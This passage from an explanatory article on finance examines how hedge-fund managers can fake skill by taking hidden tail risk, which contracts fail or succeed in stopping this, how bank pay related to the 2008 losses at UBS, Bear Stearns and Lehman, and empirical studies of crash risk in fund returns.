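0.20 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1) × 0.98⁹ × 1.05¹⁰ × $100 million = $43.3 million

This is the bonus a mimic receives if the fund survives. The chance of that is only 38.6%, so his expected bonus is about $16.7 million. Their September 2008 draft incorrectly presents the full amount as the expected bonus. It also gives the expected bonus discounted at 5% a year as about $26 million, when it should be about $10 million.

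With the mistake corrected, postponement looks more useful, but it still doesn't solve the problem. The mimic can also expect $24 million in management fees along the way, for a total of about $41 million, only slightly less than the $42 million he would expect with annual bonuses. His unpaid bonus stays in the fund and keeps growing at the faked rate, which makes up for the chance of losing it. Postponement does raise the skilled manager's fees to $86 million, because her unpaid bonus grows too, so the mimic's expected fees fall from 57% of hers to 47%.

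A clawback would make the manager return old fees after a failure. Suppose it works perfectly, so that a mimic whose fund fails at any time in the ten years repays all his fees. He then has a 38.6% chance of keeping $74 million, which is worth about $29 million on average. The clawback takes away the $13 million he would have earned from funds that failed, but the gamble is still valuable to him because he can't end up with less than he started with.

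| Contract | Mimic's expected fees | Skilled manager's fees |
|---|---|---|
| Two and twenty every year | $42 million | $74 million |
| The same with a high-water mark | $42 million | $74 million |
| 2% every year, 20% after ten years | $41 million | $86 million |
| Two and twenty with a perfect clawback | $29 million | $74 million |

(The table ignores interest on fees already paid.)

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, covers clawbacks as well as postponement and penalties. Foster and Young concluded that a mimic could still capture "a sizable amount" of the fees intended for superior managers, and the corrected figures support this. They also concluded that postponement and clawbacks would not end the gaming unless managers disclosed their positions and strategies.

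### Making the manager risk money

Under all of these contracts, the mimic can lose only his fees. Requiring managers to invest in their own funds would put his own money at risk, but he would still profit on average. Suppose he must put in $10 million of the fund's $100 million. Leaving interest aside, he has a 38.6% chance of turning it into $25.9 million and a 61.4% chance of losing it, so on average he ends up with the $10 million he put in. He also collects fees on the other $90 million.

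Foster and Young showed this for a stake of any size. Let *P* be the product of all the yearly factors, *x*₁ × *x*₂ × …, and let θ be the manager's share of the fund. If *F* is the total fee for each dollar of clients' money, the two managers end with

skilled manager: θ*P* + (1 − θ)*F*

mimic, on average: θ + (1 − θ)*F* ÷ *P*

The mimic's amount is the skilled manager's divided by *P*, for any value of θ. He could also cancel the stake by making the opposite trades in a private account, such as buying some of the options his fund sells.

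Foster and Young considered penalties the most satisfactory remedy in theory. The manager places a sum *D* in escrow, where a third party holds it until the contract ends, and forfeits it if the fund fails. Now the mimic can lose money. But the skilled manager gives something up as well, because she could have invested *D* herself and turned it into *DP*. She will accept the contract only if the fee *F*, here the total for the whole fund, makes up for this:

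*F* > *D*(*P* − 1)

The mimic has a 1/*P* chance of earning *F* and otherwise loses *D*. He will accept if

*F* ÷ *P* − *D*(1 − 1/*P*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by *P* and rearranging gives *F* > *D*(*P* − 1), the same condition as hers. In the ten-year example *P* is 2.594, so with $30 million in escrow each of them would require a fee of more than $47.8 million, and no fee would attract one without the other.

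This proof assumes that the skilled manager can earn the same high returns on her own money, but some managers can't. A bank trader's skill may depend on the bank's research and its flow of client orders, and the bank may forbid private trading. If this trader would otherwise keep the $30 million in Treasury bills, she gives up nothing by leaving it in escrow and would accept a fee of $20 million. The mimic would refuse, because he would have a 38.6% chance of gaining $20 million and a 61.4% chance of losing $30 million, an average loss of $10.7 million. Penalties can therefore separate skilled traders from mimics when the skill works only inside a particular firm. In practice, though, few traders have $30 million to put in escrow, and those who do may not be the most skilled.

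### Risk aversion and option prices

So far we have assumed that the mimic is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average earnings. This assumption matters a great deal once he has his own money in the fund.

Suppose a manager with $12 million must invest $10 million of it in the $100 million fund, and is considering faking a 10% excess return for one year. He ends with $17.6 million, including fees, if the year goes well and $2.1 million if the fund fails. If he stayed out and bought Treasury bills instead, he would have $12.6 million. With a risk aversion of 3, the value used earlier for the manipulation-proof measure, he would value the gamble at no more than a guaranteed $6.5 million and turn it down. With a risk aversion of 1, he would value it at $14.5 million and take it. An equity stake can therefore deter cautious managers, provided they can't hedge it, but bolder ones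 may gamble even with most of their wealth at risk.

Risk aversion also weakens the result on penalties. A cautious mimic would want more than $47.8 million to face a 61% chance of losing $30 million, so a contract that paid slightly above that figure would attract only the skilled manager. But Foster and Young assume that the skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10% every year, which they acknowledged is a much stronger condition than beating it by 10% on average. Real skilled managers have bad years, so they would also want compensation for the chance of losing the escrow.

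Foster and Young replied that a cautious mimic can spread his risk. He could start several funds, apparently under separate management, and have each bet on a different event. With twenty funds, the chance that all of them fail within ten years is only about 1 in 17,000, and his earnings would probably be close to the average. This works in theory, but he would have to find twenty groups of clients and twenty unrelated events, and hide the connection between the funds.

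The theorem also assumes that the mimic can sell options for at least their expected payout, which he might not always manage. If buyers paid him 9.1 cents for options worth 10 cents, his chance of lasting ten years would fall from 38.6% to 34.9%, which is still high enough for the scheme to be profitable.

But sellers of crash insurance usually collect more than the expected payout, which helps the mimic. Suppose, in the Black-Scholes model, that shares return four percentage points a year more than Treasury bills and have a volatility of 16%. A one-year put priced as if it had a 9.1% chance of paying out would actually have about a 5.6% chance, so a mimic who sells such puts every year has a 56% chance of lasting ten years. His clients earn something for bearing crash risk, but they could have sold the puts themselves without paying two and twenty.

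### Whether reputation restrains managers

The prospect of losing future fees may restrain a manager more than any clause in a contract. Two models of high-water marks support this idea for managers who have something worth protecting. In *The economics of hedge funds*, Yang and co-authors studied a risk-neutral manager with a good strategy who can borrow to enlarge it. After losses the manager borrows less, because liquidation would end a valuable stream of fees, most of them management fees. In *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, Drechsler (2010) found that losses make a manager more cautious if his outside opportunities are poor, if clients are strict about closing the fund, or if management fees are high, but lead him to gamble otherwise.

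A mimic has less incentive to stop gambling, because his returns would then drop to the benchmark and clients would have no reason to keep paying him. Until the fund fails, his record is identical to the skilled manager's, so he can also attract new money. Foster and Young extended their theorem to cover these inflows. If new clients add 10% to the fund each year in the example above, the mimic's expected fees rise from $42 million to about $67 million.

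A good reputation can even increase the temptation. In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015), investors watch a manager's returns and keep updating their belief about whether he is skilled. An unskilled manager can also produce good returns, but doing so takes effort. With a middling reputation, he works to improve it. Once he is a star, he exploits his status and makes less effort. If his reputation falls too low, investors give him no money, so he has no chance to prove himself.

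Di Maggio then let the manager sell disaster insurance, which improves his reputation with little effort. If investors pull their money out of every fund after a disaster, the manager loses his clients whatever he does, so he has no reason to prepare for one. Investors may instead reward managers who were hedged, as they rewarded John Paulson and Michael Burry for betting against subprime mortgages before 2008. Even then, the manager may still prefer to sell insurance, because hedging costs money every year without a disaster and his reputation suffers while he waits.

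The price of insurance can make this worse. In the model, the dealers on the other side of the trade worry more about being outwitted when the manager has a strong reputation, so he can collect a higher premium. That improves his results and his reputation, which raises the premium again. This effect depends on dealers assuming that a famous seller of insurance probably knows something they don't, so it might not hold in a large market where they can't tell who is selling. The case in which investors abandon every fund together doesn't require this assumption.

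Di Maggio held the contract fixed and studied the effect of reputation alone. The model therefore shows that reputation can fail as a substitute for a good contract, but it leaves open whether a better contract could fix the problem.

### Contracts that move the pay date

Makarov and Plantin designed a contract that separates skill from hidden risk. They began with a model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, in which a fund's manager and investors gradually learn from the fund's returns how skilled the manager is. Investors move their money accordingly, and a larger fund is harder to run well. Makarov and Plantin also let the manager secretly take gambles with any pattern of gains and losses.

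When contracts are short, some managers gamble. They are more tempted when a skilled manager can earn a lot for each unit of risk, because a good result then impresses investors more. They are also more tempted when skill still improves returns in a large fund, because a good reputation then brings in more profit. The model predicts that "fallen stars", managers who showed great promise and then had disappointing results, are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version, managers who can choose any gamble sell disaster insurance and randomly vary the premium so that investors can't recognise the trade. The smooth 1% a month in the earlier examples is therefore easier to spot than the returns of a manager who disguises the trade this way.

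Makarov and Plantin judged high-water marks somewhat less harshly than Foster and Young did. They found that a fee on gains above a high-water mark doesn't encourage gambling if clients neither add nor withdraw money in response to results, but generally fails to prevent gambling if they do. Foster and Young asked whether the mark would keep out someone with no skill, while Makarov and Plantin asked whether a manager who may have some skill would rather gamble than trade honestly.

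Their own contract uses the fact that a gamble can fool investors only for a while. It postpones pay to a date that changes with the manager's cumulative performance. The promised amount also changes, so that it is always at least as much as the manager could get by leaving. Otherwise, a manager with a good record could threaten to quit and demand the money early. In the model, the contract completely removes the incentive to gamble.

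This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because the contract solves the alignment problem but not the separation problem. Makarov and Plantin's manager doesn't privately know at the start that he has no skill, and the contract gives him no reason to fake it. The contract also needs enough time for it to become clear whether the manager has skill. By Foster and Young's figures, a mimic who fakes 10% a year still has a 15% chance of an unbroken record after twenty years, when many managers would be close to retirement.

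Makarov and Plantin saw their result as theoretical support for proposals by regulators and banks, after the 2008 crisis, to defer and claw back bankers' bonuses. But they added that the payment dates should depend on performance. Their contract relies on this feature, and a rule that makes everyone wait the same number of years lacks it.

### Contracts based on more than returns

Foster and Young's theorem applies to contracts that depend only on returns. They worried that such contracts could ruin the market for skilled managers too, and compared hedge funds to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones and so won't pay much for either. They thought hedge funds might be worse, because anyone can set up a fund that earns good returns for years while hiding the risk of a crash. A skilled manager can also add to her returns by taking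 hidden risk, so a client who has found real skill may still be exposed to a crash.

Foster and Young advised skilled managers to reveal more about their strategies and to give clients risk figures that an outsider could verify. A contract could then make the fee depend on the positions as well as the returns, for example by paying no bonus to a fund that had sold more crash insurance than it declared. Such a clause would catch Oz, who sells his options openly and holds them for a year. It would be harder to catch a mimic who gambles for one day a year, or a fund like Lo's second one, which never holds an option. Foster and Young thought it would be "extremely challenging" to design a measure of risk that managers couldn't get around with derivatives.

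## What did bank pay reward before 2008, and did it cause the losses?

A hedge-fund client sees little more than monthly returns, but a bank should know far more about its traders because it owns their positions. It also sets their bonuses, so in principle it can stop them from selling hidden crash insurance. Three years before the financial crisis, economists were arguing about whether financial firms would stop them.

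### The argument at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented his paper at a central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He started with the banks of the 1950s and 1960s. Regulation limited competition, so bank managers earned largely fixed salaries and had little to gain from a risky loan. They also had a lot to lose, because nervous depositors could withdraw their money and bring down the bank. Deposits were safe, but the system was very inefficient.

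Deregulation brought competition, and investors wanted managers who would look for good returns. Managers' pay came to depend on their returns, especially compared with their rivals'. Rajan argued that this comparison leads managers to take hidden tail risk outside their benchmark to get ahead of rivals, and to copy rivals' more visible investments to avoid falling behind. He expected unproven managers to take more tail risk and established ones to copy more.

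Copying makes the tail risk worse. If everyone buys the same overpriced assets, prices move further from what the assets are worth, and a sudden large fall becomes more likely. A manager who suspects this still has little reason to bet against the crowd. If prices take three years to fall, many of his clients may have left by then. If he joins the crowd and prices collapse, he can blame his losses on the collapse and find a job at another fund.

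Low interest rates add to the pressure to take risks. Rajan described a typical hedge-fund fee as 1% of assets plus 20% of any return above a minimum, which was often zero. With a minimum of zero, a manager who simply holds Treasury bills earns a performance fee of 1% of assets when the bills pay 5%. When the bills pay 1%, that fee drops to 0.2%, and he has to take risks to earn more.

Rajan expected banks to satisfy this appetite for risk, since they earned money by creating whatever assets were in demand, including risky mortgages. They would also have to keep some of the risk. If banks then lost money and nobody knew which ones had, they might stop lending to each other, and there could be "a full blown financial crisis". He thought this was unlikely but admitted he couldn't estimate the probability.

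Rajan suggested that managers should invest a fixed share of their pay in the funds they ran and leave it there for several years. Of 2,364 managers in a hedge-fund database, 811 already reported a personal investment in their own fund, and among the 179 who gave an amount, the median was 7% of the fund's assets. But Rajan noted that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management also had large stakes in their fund.

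Kohn (2005), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* that most asset managers work for institutions, such as banks and mutual fund companies, that are in the market "for the long haul". These employers suffer if their staff chase short-term gains or disguise risks from customers, so he expected them to insist on pay that discouraged both. He saw no case for governments to regulate pay, and thought firms would easily evade such rules. He cited as a warning a 1993 decision by the US Congress to tax some forms of executive pay less favourably. Companies switched to stock options, which may have contributed to the governance problems of the late 1990s.

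Kohn also doubted that the financial system had become more fragile, because output and inflation in industrial economies had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and lenders had kept lending in 2001–03 despite a steep fall in share prices and a rise in defaults. In effect, he was judging the system by a record that did not yet include the relevant loss. Rajan had already warned against this in his paper, and had added that a shock to credit markets might do more damage than a shock to share prices.

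On pay, Rajan and Kohn disagreed about whether employers and investors would restrain managers. Rajan thought investors might not try very hard, since a fund's existing clients benefit when good short-term results attract new money and lower average costs. Kohn's argument holds only if employers want to limit hidden risk and can see it. The Swiss bank UBS is a useful test because its directors did want to limit risk.

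### How UBS lost money on its safest securities

UBS wrote down the value of its assets by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of the regulator's investigation, $21.7 billion of this came from securities with the highest credit rating.

A desk in UBS's investment bank created collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) from securities backed by US mortgages, many of them subprime loans to people with weak credit histories. If borrowers default, the lowest slice of a CDO takes the first losses, and the top slice, called "super senior", takes the last. The desk sold the lower slices to investors, but few wanted the super senior slices because they paid so little interest. The desk kept them and bought more from other banks, and by the summer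 of 2007 UBS held $50 billion of them.

The trade worked as follows.

1. The desk borrowed from the rest of the bank. UBS could raise money cheaply because of its AA+ credit rating, and it lent to all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they did with the money.
2. The desk held super senior slices, which paid slightly more than the loan cost.
3. It hedged the small risk that seemed to remain. Some of this protection came from specialist bond insurers, who were themselves likely to get into trouble if CDOs lost value. Other hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.
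4. It booked the remaining margin as income immediately.

The margin was so thin that the trade was only worth doing on a huge scale. If it was 0.2% a year after all costs, the $50 billion would have earned $100 million a year, and the $21.7 billion write-down would have equaled 217 years of income. For UBS to break even on average, such a loss could happen no more than once every 217 years, and the market in these securities was far younger than that.

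A bonus based on yearly income treats the whole $100 million as profit. Some of that profit would have come from using the bank's credit rating to borrow more cheaply than the desk could have alone, rather than from choosing good securities. In its report to shareholders in April 2008, UBS admitted that its pay system provided "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as Lanka Business Online reported. With its 2008 results, the bank also admitted that it had put too much emphasis on growth and too little on controlling risks and costs, particularly in its pay systems and performance targets, according to the Risk.net article *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

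UBS's directors wanted high profits but had little appetite for risk, and the bank repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits. The directors did not block the super senior slices because the bank's measures didn't count them as risky. The value-at-risk model treated them as neutral, so they did not appear in the main internal risk reports. Senior managers saw only net positions, which left out holdings protected against the first 2% to 4% of losses, as if the hedge covered all of them. Most business lines had no limit on how much they could hold. The bank based its stress tests on historical statistics and had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

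The AAA rating was misleading too. In a falling housing market, the lower slices of a CDO can quickly lose all their value and leave the top slice exposed, which doesn't happen with an AAA corporate bond. UBS's internal auditors mentioned this to a risk committee after losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business the bank had set up. The committee asked for a thorough analysis of the investment bank's positions but got the results only after the crisis had begun.

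UBS was therefore much like the employer Kohn had described, a long-lived institution with cautious directors, but those directors could not restrain a risk they did not know about. Rajan's forecast was not quite right either, because UBS made its largest losses on the senior slices of repackaged loans. He had expected banks to keep the first-loss slices of the loans they repackaged, and insurers and pension funds to take on disaster risk through the senior ones. The American insurer AIG fitted his description better. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold default protection on super senior slices, and the US government had to rescue AIG in September 2008.

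UBS cut pay after the losses. Its chairman, Marcel Ospel, earned 90% less in 2007, although three executives who lost their jobs over the subprime losses received 33 million francs between them, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS chairman takes 90% pay cut*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission called some of the severance payments "irritating" but accepted that UBS owed them. AsianInvestor's *UBS posts $17 billion loss and restructures* reported that the bank cut investment bankers' cash bonuses by 95% after the much larger loss of 2008. Such cuts lower pay for the year of the loss but don't recover bonuses from the years when the trade looked profitable.

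### What executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman kept

The investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September. Bear Stearns's chief executive, James Cayne, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, had a holding in the bank that fell from a peak of $931 million to almost nothing. Some commentators concluded from these losses that pay could not have encouraged the two men to take excessive risks.

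Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that this omits the money executives had already taken out. They used regulatory filings to add up the cash bonuses and share sales of the top five executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008, minus what the executives paid for shares. The total was about $1.46 billion at Bear Stearns and $1.01 billion at Lehman, including a small amount of stock that kept some value after the collapse. Neither bank clawed back any bonuses.

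The table compares these amounts with the value of the executives' holdings at the start of 2000, in millions of January 2009 dollars.

| | Cayne | Four others at Bear Stearns | Fuld | Four others at Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Share sales and remaining stock | 301 | 835 | 461 | 389 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 438 | 301 | 300 |
| Net gain | 28 | 636 | 222 | 191 |

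Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The real gains may be larger, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted missing years of bonus data as zero and probably overestimated what some Lehman executives owned at the start.

Cayne gained only $28 million in more than eight years, because he still had two-thirds of his shares when the bank collapsed. His colleagues gained far more, and the three for whom there are complete figures had sold nearly five shares for every one they still held. So the claim that executives lost everything they had gained is almost true of Cayne, but not of his colleagues.

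A positive total doesn't prove that the incentives were bad, because both banks' share prices had quadrupled by January 2007, and the executives of a cautious bank would also have taken out money in a long boom. Whether the incentives were bad depends on how one more risk would have changed an executive's expected wealth at the time of the decision. With a stake of $931 million, a hidden 1% chance of collapse would have cost Fuld about $9 million on average. If the same trade increased earnings enough to raise the share price by 2%, his stake would have gained about $19 million. He could keep this gain only by selling shares before a collapse, and he sold some every year, including about $109 million worth in 2006.

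Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This rule has little effect on long-serving executives, because the shares from five years earlier become available to sell every year, which gives them a reason to care about the current price. Lehman's stock options had an even weaker restriction. Executives who received options in February 2000 were supposed to wait four and a half years to exercise them, but could do so earlier if the share price reached $42.50, $47.50 and $52.50. The price passed all three levels within the financial year.

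Bebchuk and colleagues argued that executives had an incentive to take too much risk, but did not claim to have shown that pay caused the losses. They accepted that over-optimism might have led to the same decisions.

### Banks whose chief executives owned more stock

If chief executives gambled because they had too little at stake, banks whose chief executives owned more stock should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 US banks and other financial companies by comparing each chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006 with the company's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

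Their main measure was how many dollars a chief executive would gain if the company's share price rose by 1%. The median was about $500,000. They also looked at the percentage of the company the chief executive owned, the effect of greater share-price volatility on the value of his options, and the ratio of his cash bonus to his salary.

Companies did worse when their chief executives had more dollars at stake. A one-standard-deviation increase in the main measure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a 2008 return on equity 10.5 points lower. The five largest stakes belonged to the heads of Bear Stearns, Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Countrywide and Corus Bankshares, none of which survived the crisis as an independent company.

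The other measures gave weaker results. The percentage of the company that the chief executive owned had no statistically significant relationship with returns. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses had lower returns in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for company size, earlier share returns and book-to-market ratio. They found no sign that options whose value rose more with volatility led to worse returns.

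These results count against the idea that chief executives took risks because they had little to lose. But a large shareholding encourages long-term thinking only if the share price reflects the bank's long-term prospects, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledged that their argument depends on this. UBS's own managers didn't know the extent of its mortgage exposure, so investors could hardly have allowed for it in the share price. In such a case, a chief executive who owns a lot of stock gains from the extra income and isn't immediately penalized for the risk.

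The mortgage boom may also explain the negative relationship, because the companies that gained the most from it would have had richer chief executives in 2006 and more to lose in 2007. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for share returns in 2006, but this may not fully account for a boom that had lasted several years.

Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman found that executives' annual pay, adjusted for company size, was related to measures of bank risk. This fits the view that pay encouraged risk-taking, but banks already in risky businesses may also have had to pay more to attract and keep executives.

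### Whether the executives knew

Few executives behaved as though they expected a collapse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that chief executives sold off their holdings in 2007 and 2008, and many had kept options they could already have exercised. The large sales at Bear Stearns and Lehman are compatible with this, because executives who sell some shares every year are reducing their dependence on one company. If they had expected a crash, they would have sold nearly everything.

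UBS's managers also kept adding to their super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken on incalculable risks solely to get a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored the danger.

But pay can affect how hard people look for bad news, even if nobody is dishonest. The regulator reported that UBS's traders found risk controls tedious and pressed for quick decisions, and that controllers tended to do their checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. Meanwhile, the bank's own research analysts were giving investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" (They didn't expect AAA securities to suffer either.)

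### Traders and chief executives

Most of this evidence covers top executives, because US companies must disclose pay for only a handful of them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four best-paid executives below each chief executive. These executives' cash bonuses averaged 3.2 times their salaries, compared with 1.1 times at non-financial companies, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relationship between their incentives and the company's results.

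At UBS, a single desk built up the super senior position, and senior managers saw only a net figure. Traders usually own much less of the bank than a chief executive does and depend more on this year's bonus, so hidden tail risk should tempt them more. But none of the studies described here measured traders' pay, so they don't show whether it mattered more than executives' pay.

UBS's lending terms suggest one way a desk's incentives might matter. If the margin on the super senior slices was 0.2%, an extra internal charge of 0.2% for borrowing would have left no profit to base a bonus on. UBS didn't introduce a more risk-sensitive funding model until the second and third quarters of 2007.

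### Whether shareholders wanted the risk

Some of the risk may have been in shareholders' interests when the banks took it. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and has borrowed $95 of this, so $5 belongs to its shareholders. It makes a trade with a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $99, which has an expected profit of zero. If the trade succeeds, the shareholders gain $1. If it fails, they lose their $5 and the lenders lose the other $94. On average,

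shareholders: 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $5 = +$0.94

lenders: −0.01 × $94 = −$0.94

A chief executive who cares only about shareholders would make this trade. Lenders who knew about it would charge more interest, but they may not know, and depositors with government insurance have little reason to ask. Fahlenbrach and Stulz pointed to a 1995 study that fits this explanation. In it, Crawford, Ezzell and Miles found that after the US deregulated its banks, the link between chief executives' pay and performance strengthened most at banks with less capital. They attributed this to deposit insurance whose price did not reflect each bank's risk.

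Shareholders do have reasons to be careful. A bank that fails loses its future profits as well as its capital, and some businesses, such as derivatives trading, need a strong credit rating. We also can't infer what shareholders wanted from their later losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz thought it plausible that chief executives did what they believed the stock market would welcome, and that the results were much worse than the executives expected.

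If so, tying pay more closely to the share price would not have prevented the losses, even if executives had to wait longer to sell their shares. Bebchuk and colleagues recommended linking pay to long-term results. That should help when a risk is hidden from shareholders, but it does much less when shareholders gain at the lenders' expense. Rajan had suggested in 2005 that managers should hold the full range of their institution's securities, including its debt. In the example above, a manager with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt would gain 0.94 cents on average from the shares and lose the same amount on the debt, so they would have no reason to make the trade.

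## How common is hidden tail risk in investment funds?

Banks publish almost nothing about individual trading desks, but thousands of hedge funds report their returns to commercial databases that investors use to find new managers. Economists have searched these returns for signs that funds are selling crash insurance. They usually can't see the funds' positions, so they look for steady gains in normal markets and heavy losses when the stock market falls a long way.

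### Returns that resemble sold puts

One way to find the pattern is to add an option to the usual regression:

fund return = *a* + *b* × (market return) + *c* × (return on a put option) + error

If a fund rises and falls in proportion to the market, *c* is zero, and if it behaves as though it had sold puts, *c* is negative. *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* (Agarwal and Naik, 2004) explained fund returns with a mixture of ordinary investments and option strategies. Many of the strategies that trade shares had payoffs like a sold put on the market index. An investor who judged them only by average return and volatility would have underestimated the tail risk.

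In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) tested whether an investor could have earned hedge-fund returns just by selling puts. They built portfolios of cash and sold puts on the S&P 500, allowed for margin and trading costs, and picked those that matched a hedge-fund index's average return before fees. From 1996 to 2010, these portfolios also matched the risks of the indexes, and they tracked the indexes' falls from peak to trough more closely than portfolios based on ordinary regressions.

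A match like this could come from choosing the portfolio after seeing the results. Jurek and Stafford therefore chose portfolios using data up to June 2003 and tested them over the next seven and a half years, which included the 2008 crisis. For funds that trade in shares, the put-selling portfolios still matched risks and returns better than the ordinary models.

Over this period, hedge funds' Sharpe ratios before fees were about three times that of the S&P 500, and the broad hedge fund indexes fell by at most about 20%, compared with 50% for shares. Standard models implied that investors needed only 0% to 3% a year above the risk-free rate to compensate for the risk. The funds returned over 6% more than the risk-free rate, so they appeared to have a large alpha. Jurek and Stafford calculated that an endowment with a third to a half of its money in hedge funds should have required 6.9% to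 8.7% above the risk-free rate. That put its alpha between −2.5% and −0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that hedge funds as a group carry crash risk, but it doesn't show how many of them do. An index would look much the same whether every fund took a little of the risk or a quarter of them took a lot. The method would also miss a manager like Foster and Young's Oz if he sold insurance against a Florida hurricane, because his loss would be unrelated to the stock market and would barely move an average of thousands of funds.

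Many databases leave out closed funds, which probably hides some of the danger as well. Jurek and Stafford cited Malkiel and Saha's finding that adding closed funds to one database lowered the average return by 4.4 percentage points a year.

### How a fund comes to resemble a put seller

A manager can produce this pattern of returns without trading options. When one company agrees to buy another, the target's share price usually stays a little below the offer because the deal might fail. A merger arbitrage fund buys the target's shares and earns the difference if the deal goes through. Deals fail more often when the stock market drops, so a fund with many of these positions makes small gains in most months and loses on several at once in a crash.

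Lending has a similar payoff. A bondholder receives interest while the company can pay, and takes a loss if its assets become worth less than its debts, like someone who has sold a put on those assets. Funds that buy troubled companies in the hope of a recovery also do well unless the economy deteriorates quickly, when these companies are likely to fail first. Jurek and Stafford pointed out that nearly all of these funds use borrowed money and outside investors' capital, which becomes more expensive after a loss.

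A sold-put pattern in a fund's returns is weak evidence of the manager's intentions. A merger specialist who has studied every deal and a mimic who wants five years of fees could have the same record. The returns also wouldn't show whether the specialist had explained the risk to every client.

### Nickels in front of a steamroller

Traders describe fixed-income arbitrage, which bets on small price differences between related bonds and contracts, as "picking up nickels in front of a steamroller". In *Risk and Return in Fixed-Income Arbitrage*, Duarte, Longstaff and Yu (2007) tested this description by simulating five common strategies with realistic trading costs, using data that started as early as 1988 and ended in 2004. They gave each strategy enough capital to keep its annual volatility at 10%.

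The simplest was the swap-spread trade, on which Long-Term Capital Management reportedly lost $1.6 billion. The fund receives a fixed margin and pays a floating one. The floating margin is the gap between the rate at which banks lend to each other and the rate on loans secured by government bonds. It averaged 0.27 percentage points over sixteen years and rarely changed much. If the fixed margin is 0.50 points, the fund earns about 0.23 points a year.

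But a similar gap between bank and government rates reached nearly 5 points around the 1974 oil embargo. Three months at that level would cost the fund about 1.1 points, or nearly five years of normal profit. In the five-year version of the trade, the simulated fund put up about $9 of capital for every $100 of bonds, so it would lose roughly 12% of that capital, not counting any fall in the position's market value.

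Despite this danger, most of the simulated strategies had positively skewed returns, meaning their largest gains outweighed their largest losses. The exception was volatility arbitrage, which sells interest-rate options. Three strategies that required complex models also had alpha after Duarte and colleagues adjusted for the risks of shares and bonds. Together they earned 0.53% a month before fees and 0.28% after a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee. The swap-spread trade had no significant alpha, so its profits were ordinary compensation for market risk.

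Actual funds looked very different from the simulated ones. Two indexes of fixed-income arbitrage funds from 1994 to 2004 had skewness of −3.23 and −3.07, which indicates occasional severe losses. Duarte and colleagues suggested that database biases and changes in borrowing might explain part of the difference. Borrowing seems more likely, since a database that leaves out failed funds should make losses look milder. A real fund may borrow more as markets get quieter and then have to sell at the worst prices when lenders ask for their money back, while a simulated fund keeps its risk steady and never faces such requests. The real funds' returns were also only weakly correlated with the simulated ones, so they may have been doing other trades as well.

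One objection is that the simulation might have missed the relevant disaster. Duarte and colleagues replied that they had adjusted for the returns on bank shares, bank bonds and other assets that a financial crisis would also hurt. Investors in those assets should already earn a premium for that risk, so any remaining alpha must come from something else. This reply is reasonable for a crisis that hits banks and arbitrage funds together. It is weaker for a crisis in which many arbitrage funds hold the same positions and have to sell them at once, which need not affect bank shares nearly as much.

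The data also ended too early to settle the question, and covered only four years for one of the three profitable strategies. Assets in fixed-income arbitrage funds fell from almost $59 billion in mid-2008 to about $23.5 billion by the end of that year.

### What losing funds earned

In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021) estimated what 5,917 hedge funds earned and charged in fees between 1995 and 2016. They worked backwards from the returns that funds reported after fees. They defined profit as what a fund made above its management fee and, for most funds, a minimum return based on short-term interest rates.

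Over their lives, 2,767 of the funds made no profit in this sense. They still collected incentive fees averaging 0.79% of assets a year, on top of management fees of 1.5%. The funds collected the incentive fees in good years and later lost the profits from those years.

The average contract gave managers 19% of profits, but in total they received 49.6% ($113 billion in incentive fees on $228 billion of profits). The table breaks down the difference by cause.

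| Included in the calculation | Incentive fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|
| Only profits that investors did not later lose in the same fund | 19.1% |
| Also losses that funds never recovered | 34.5% |
| Also fees on profits later lost, where the investor withdrew | 42.9% |
| Also fees on profits later lost, where the fund closed | 48.3% |
| Also fees on profits later lost, where the investor was still waiting | 49.6% |

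Most of the funds had a high-water mark, but it protects an investor only while she stays in the fund and the fund stays open. Funds below their high-water mark were three to four times as likely to close as funds above it, and investors tended to withdraw after losses. Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that withdrawing helped them, because the funds they left did slightly better afterwards than the funds they joined.

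Private equity funds also usually charge 20% of profits, but their effective share was only about 22%, because they mostly calculate the fee on profits over the life of the fund.

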